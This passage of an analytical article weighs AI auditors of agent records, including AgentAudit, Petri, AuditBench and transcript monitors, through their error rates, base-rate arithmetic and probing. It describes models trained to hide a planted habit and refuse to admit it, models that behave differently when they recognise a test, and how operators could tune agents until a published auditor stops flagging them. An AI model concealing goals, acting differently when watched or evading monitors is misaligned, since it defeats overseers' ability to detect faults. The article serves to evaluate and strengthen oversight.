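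In the main test, five models each attempted nine tasks once, for 45 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest average score, at 95.1, followed by GPT-5 at 80.6, Sarvam 105B at 57.6, Llama 3.3 70B at 45.7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 22.6. Claude Sonnet 5 also scored every run, a limitation that Nag and colleagues acknowledge.

These scores rank the agents but don't show how often AgentAudit is right, because nobody compared its verdicts with independent ones. Some of its verdicts look wrong. On a trip-planning task with no attack, AgentAudit scored Claude Sonnet 5 at 90 and GPT-5 at 91, yet put both in the category for agents that knowingly carry out a malicious instruction.

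AgentAudit's weights can also hide a serious failure. Security counts for 8 per cent of the total, so an agent that scored 30 for security and 100 for everything else would get 94.4. If its security score were 29.9, a cap would cut the total to 30. AgentAudit also compares each run with a hidden correct answer and an expected sequence of tool calls. A researcher can supply those for an invented task, but an outsider examining an operator's records usually can't.

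| Reader | What it looked for | Detected | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, tested by Dai and colleagues | An altered record | 49% | 5% |
| Human volunteers, same test | An altered record | 37% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 reading every action, tested by Zhang and colleagues | A harmful run | 81.5% | 11.8% |
| The same model behind a set of rules | A harmful run | 72.8% | 5.9% |
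| GPT-5.4, tested by Mohl and colleagues | Access to a test's answers | 70% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, same test | Access to a test's answers | 42% | 5% |
| Docent, checked in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* | Behaviours such as ignored instructions | Not measured | Not measured; 87 to 100% of flags correct |
| AgentAudit, by Nag and colleagues | Ten aspects of a run | Not measured | Not measured |

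### Ten altered records among 10,000

Most of these tests contained far more bad runs than an auditor would expect. Suppose an operator's agent produces 10,000 records in a month and someone has altered ten. At the rates in the table's first row, Claude would find about five of the ten and wrongly flag about 500 others, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct.

The flags would still be useful. An auditor who read 505 records chosen at random would find an average of 0.5 altered records, so the flags are about ten times better than chance. If a person needs half an hour to check a record, checking the flagged records would take about 250 hours, compared with 5,000 for the whole month's records.

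A second stage of checking would have to be much more precise. For half of the final accusations to be correct, a second stage that confirmed all five altered records could wrongly confirm only five of the 500 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. If it confirmed only four altered records, the limit would be four clean ones, or 0.8 per cent. The lowest rate in the table is 5 per cent. Running the same model again would probably not be enough, because it would tend to repeat its mistakes. A second stage that checks only the flagged records also cannot recover the five altered records that the first stage missed.

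An independently kept log, such as the mail gateway's, could supply the precision. But an auditor with that log could compare it with all 10,000 records and wouldn't need the model's flags. It makes more sense to run the software on everything first and use the model for questions the rules can't decide.

The arithmetic is similar for harmful conduct. If ten of 10,000 runs were harmful, full reading at the rates Zhang and colleagues measured would catch about eight and raise about 1,180 false alarms. The cheaper system would catch about seven and raise about 590. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, full reading would cost about $2,390 a month and the cheaper system about $730. If each false alarm took half an hour to check, people would spend 590 hours on those from full reading and 295 on those from the cheaper system. Their time would cost far more than running the model, and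 the shortage of reviewers that watchbots are supposed to overcome would recur when people had to check the alarms.

### Probing a live agent

An agent's logs show only the situations it has already met. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) warns that even logs that look comprehensive may therefore be inadequate, and proposes choosing a limited number of tests to fill the gaps.

An auditor could expose Trestman's treatment planner without access to its records by probing it with 20 pairs of invented patients, identical except for their insurance. If the operator uses the first plan the system generates for well-insured patients and the cheapest of 20 for everyone else, about one of the 20 well-insured patients and 13 of the 20 others would get a cheap, inferior plan. Ordinary software could compare the prices. The test would work only if the operator accepted the invented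 patients and could not recognise them.

Petri automates probing of this kind. One model, the auditor, invents a scenario and plays the user and the tools. The model under test responds, and a third model judges the transcript. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the first version, which tested 14 models using 111 short scenario instructions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number to 181. Two auditor models ran each instruction, and three judges scored each run, giving 1,086 scores per model tested.

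Anthropic cautions that these scores are useful mainly for comparison, because they depend on how many scenarios invite the behaviour. Petri might therefore show that version 5 of an email agent is worse than version 4, but not that version 5 leaks data in one run out of 1,000. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that the results can change with the background information the auditor model receives.

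Petri can tell very different models apart. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), one Petri score ranked models with their safety training removed as more concerning than the ordinary versions in over 99 per cent of comparisons, when reliable models did the auditing and judging. Subtler problems are harder to find. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 models to have a hidden habit, such as favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and not to admit it when asked. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about the habit.

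The AI investigator tried to guess a habit planted in each model. At least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model, and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool. With transcripts from Petri's standard scenarios, the rate fell to 30.9 per cent. Those scenarios were not designed for these habits, and investigators that read the transcript summaries asked roughly a third as many questions of their own. The test included no models without a planted habit, so it could not measure how often the investigator would report a habit that wasn't there.

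Models may behave differently when they recognise a test, so Anthropic rewrote Petri's scenarios and added a filter to remove implausible ones. Together, these changes led to a median drop of 47.3 per cent in how often Claude models remarked that they were being tested. With a drop of that size, a model that had remarked on 40 tests in 100 would still remark on about 21. However, after the changes some models overlooked the subtler opportunities to misbehave, so they never faced the choice the test was about.

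### Should the auditor's code be public?

Anyone can look for mistakes in a published auditor and suggest fixes. For example, Anthropic invites outsiders to contribute scenarios to Petri. Dai and colleagues gave their own rules to an attacking model, and the model found a gap that a one-line change closed. An operator accused of a violation can also rerun a published auditor and challenge the result.

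The same access lets an operator adjust its agent until the auditor stops flagging it. Zhang and colleagues show how quickly this kind of tuning can work, although they tuned the auditor instead. Five rounds of automatic revision raised its detection rate from 47.5 to 95 per cent on the runs used for tuning, and the rate on unseen runs was 78 per cent. An operator with a copy of the auditor could use a similar process to reduce flags on its own agent without making the agent safer.

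The harm from operators tuning their agents to pass an audit depends on what the auditor checks. An operator that tunes its agent to satisfy a complete rule, such as one requiring a grant for every email, has complied with the rule, so there is little reason to keep such checks secret. But if the auditor relies on a model's judgement, the operator may only have learned what the model misses. Probing has a similar weakness, since an agent can learn the right answers to known scenarios. In AuditBench, the investigator's average success rate ranged from 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models to 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had received stronger training against confessing.

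Auditors could publish their code, criteria and measured error rates but withhold new scenarios until after each audit. They could also choose at random from several models to read the records, so that an operator could not tune its agent to just one. Keeping all of the code secret would offer less protection than it seems to, because an operator can also learn from the verdicts it receives month after month.

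### When auditor and agent run on the same model

Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed, rather than measured, how often an auditor misses the same faults as an agent built on the same model. The measurements so far are mixed. In a study by Dai and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the fault in 91 per cent of runs when the agent used the same model, compared with 88 per cent for runs by OpenAI's model and 83 per cent for runs by DeepSeek's. Sharing a model with the agent did not obviously hurt. But the auditors in that study were looking for a fault in a program, and a model might be worse at recognising its own bad judgement.

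Different models can also miss the same cases. In the study by Mohl and colleagues, GPT-5.4 detected 70 per cent of the runs that had access to a test's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 42 per cent. If their misses had been independent, at least one would have caught about 83 per cent. Together they caught 75 per cent, though 83 per cent is within that estimate's range of uncertainty.

The Petri audits in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both auditor and judge, so the judge could easily miss whatever the auditor had failed to explore.

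Auditors can also share a supplier's restrictions. Anthropic's safety filters sometimes blocked the records that Zhang and colleagues submitted, mostly those of malicious runs. The researchers counted each blocked record as a flag, so their detection rates partly reflect the filters. In practice, an auditor would need a second model ready, as Hugging Face did in July.

### Who answers for a wrong finding

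A model can't pay damages or lose a professional licence. Open-source licences usually disclaim liability, so an operator wrongly accused by a volunteer's auditing bot would probably get nothing from the people who wrote it. Whoever runs the auditor and publishes its finding is the sensible person to hold responsible. If a consumer group automatically published 500 false accusations a month alongside five correct ones, it would soon face lawsuits, and nobody would trust the correct ones.

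A named person or firm should therefore sign each finding after checking the evidence, and the operator should have a chance to reply before publication. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, between 4 and 15 per cent of the passages that the three models cited did not appear in the material. A text search would expose such invented quotations, but deciding whether a genuine quotation proves the accusation takes longer.

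When the auditor works for the operator, the operator should bear the consequences of the auditor's mistakes. The system built by Zhang and colleagues shuts down any agent it flags, so 590 false alarms a month would interrupt work that many customers are waiting for.

The same question arises when an AI auditor misses a violation, as it already does when a human auditor is negligent. To judge whether someone relied too heavily on an AI auditor, a court would need to know which version they used and what error rates they had reason to expect. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), a study of practitioners who test AI systems with the help of agents, recommends keeping versions of the auditing agents and their prompts, and evaluating them regularly. UK AISI advises people who build transcript scanners to check a subset of the results against human judgement, using several judges where the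 question is subjective.

### A trial with planted violations

None of these studies compares AI auditors with professional human auditors on the records of deployed agents. The volunteers in the table, who did worse than Claude, were not professionals. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a framework for AI agents that do scientific research, includes one of the closest designs. It tests whether an audit agent can identify false claims planted in agent-written reports. In a separate study, some human experts review the same kind of report with an audit agent and others review it without AI. A similar trial on operators' records could settle much of the dispute.

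An independent team would take several thousand runs from different operators and plant violations in some of them, such as unapproved emails, needless disclosures and missing entries. The people who build the auditors would not see these cases beforehand. The violations would have to look natural. Dai and colleagues fixed their method of altering records five times before a strong model could no longer tell the altered copy from the original when shown both.

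Mohl and colleagues estimate that about 100 confirmed cases would measure a detection rate of 85 per cent to within 8.5 percentage points. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent, an auditor would have to examine about 3,000 clean runs without wrongly flagging any. People would need to check every flag on a supposedly clean run, since the auditor might have found a violation that nobody planted.

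The trial would compare ordinary software, AI auditors, professional human auditors, and professionals who start from the AI's flags. Human auditors could read a sample of 500 runs that included all 100 violations, which would take each about 250 hours. But they might look harder than usual because one run in five would contain a violation, so a smaller group should work through a long series of runs with very few violations.

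Finally, the operators would receive the auditors' code, adjust their agents, and go through a second round with new violations. If AI auditors still caught more violations than the professionals did for the same number of hours spent on false alarms, that would be a strong reason to rely on them. If software and a well-chosen human sample did as well as the AI auditors, operators could have their agents audited without AI.
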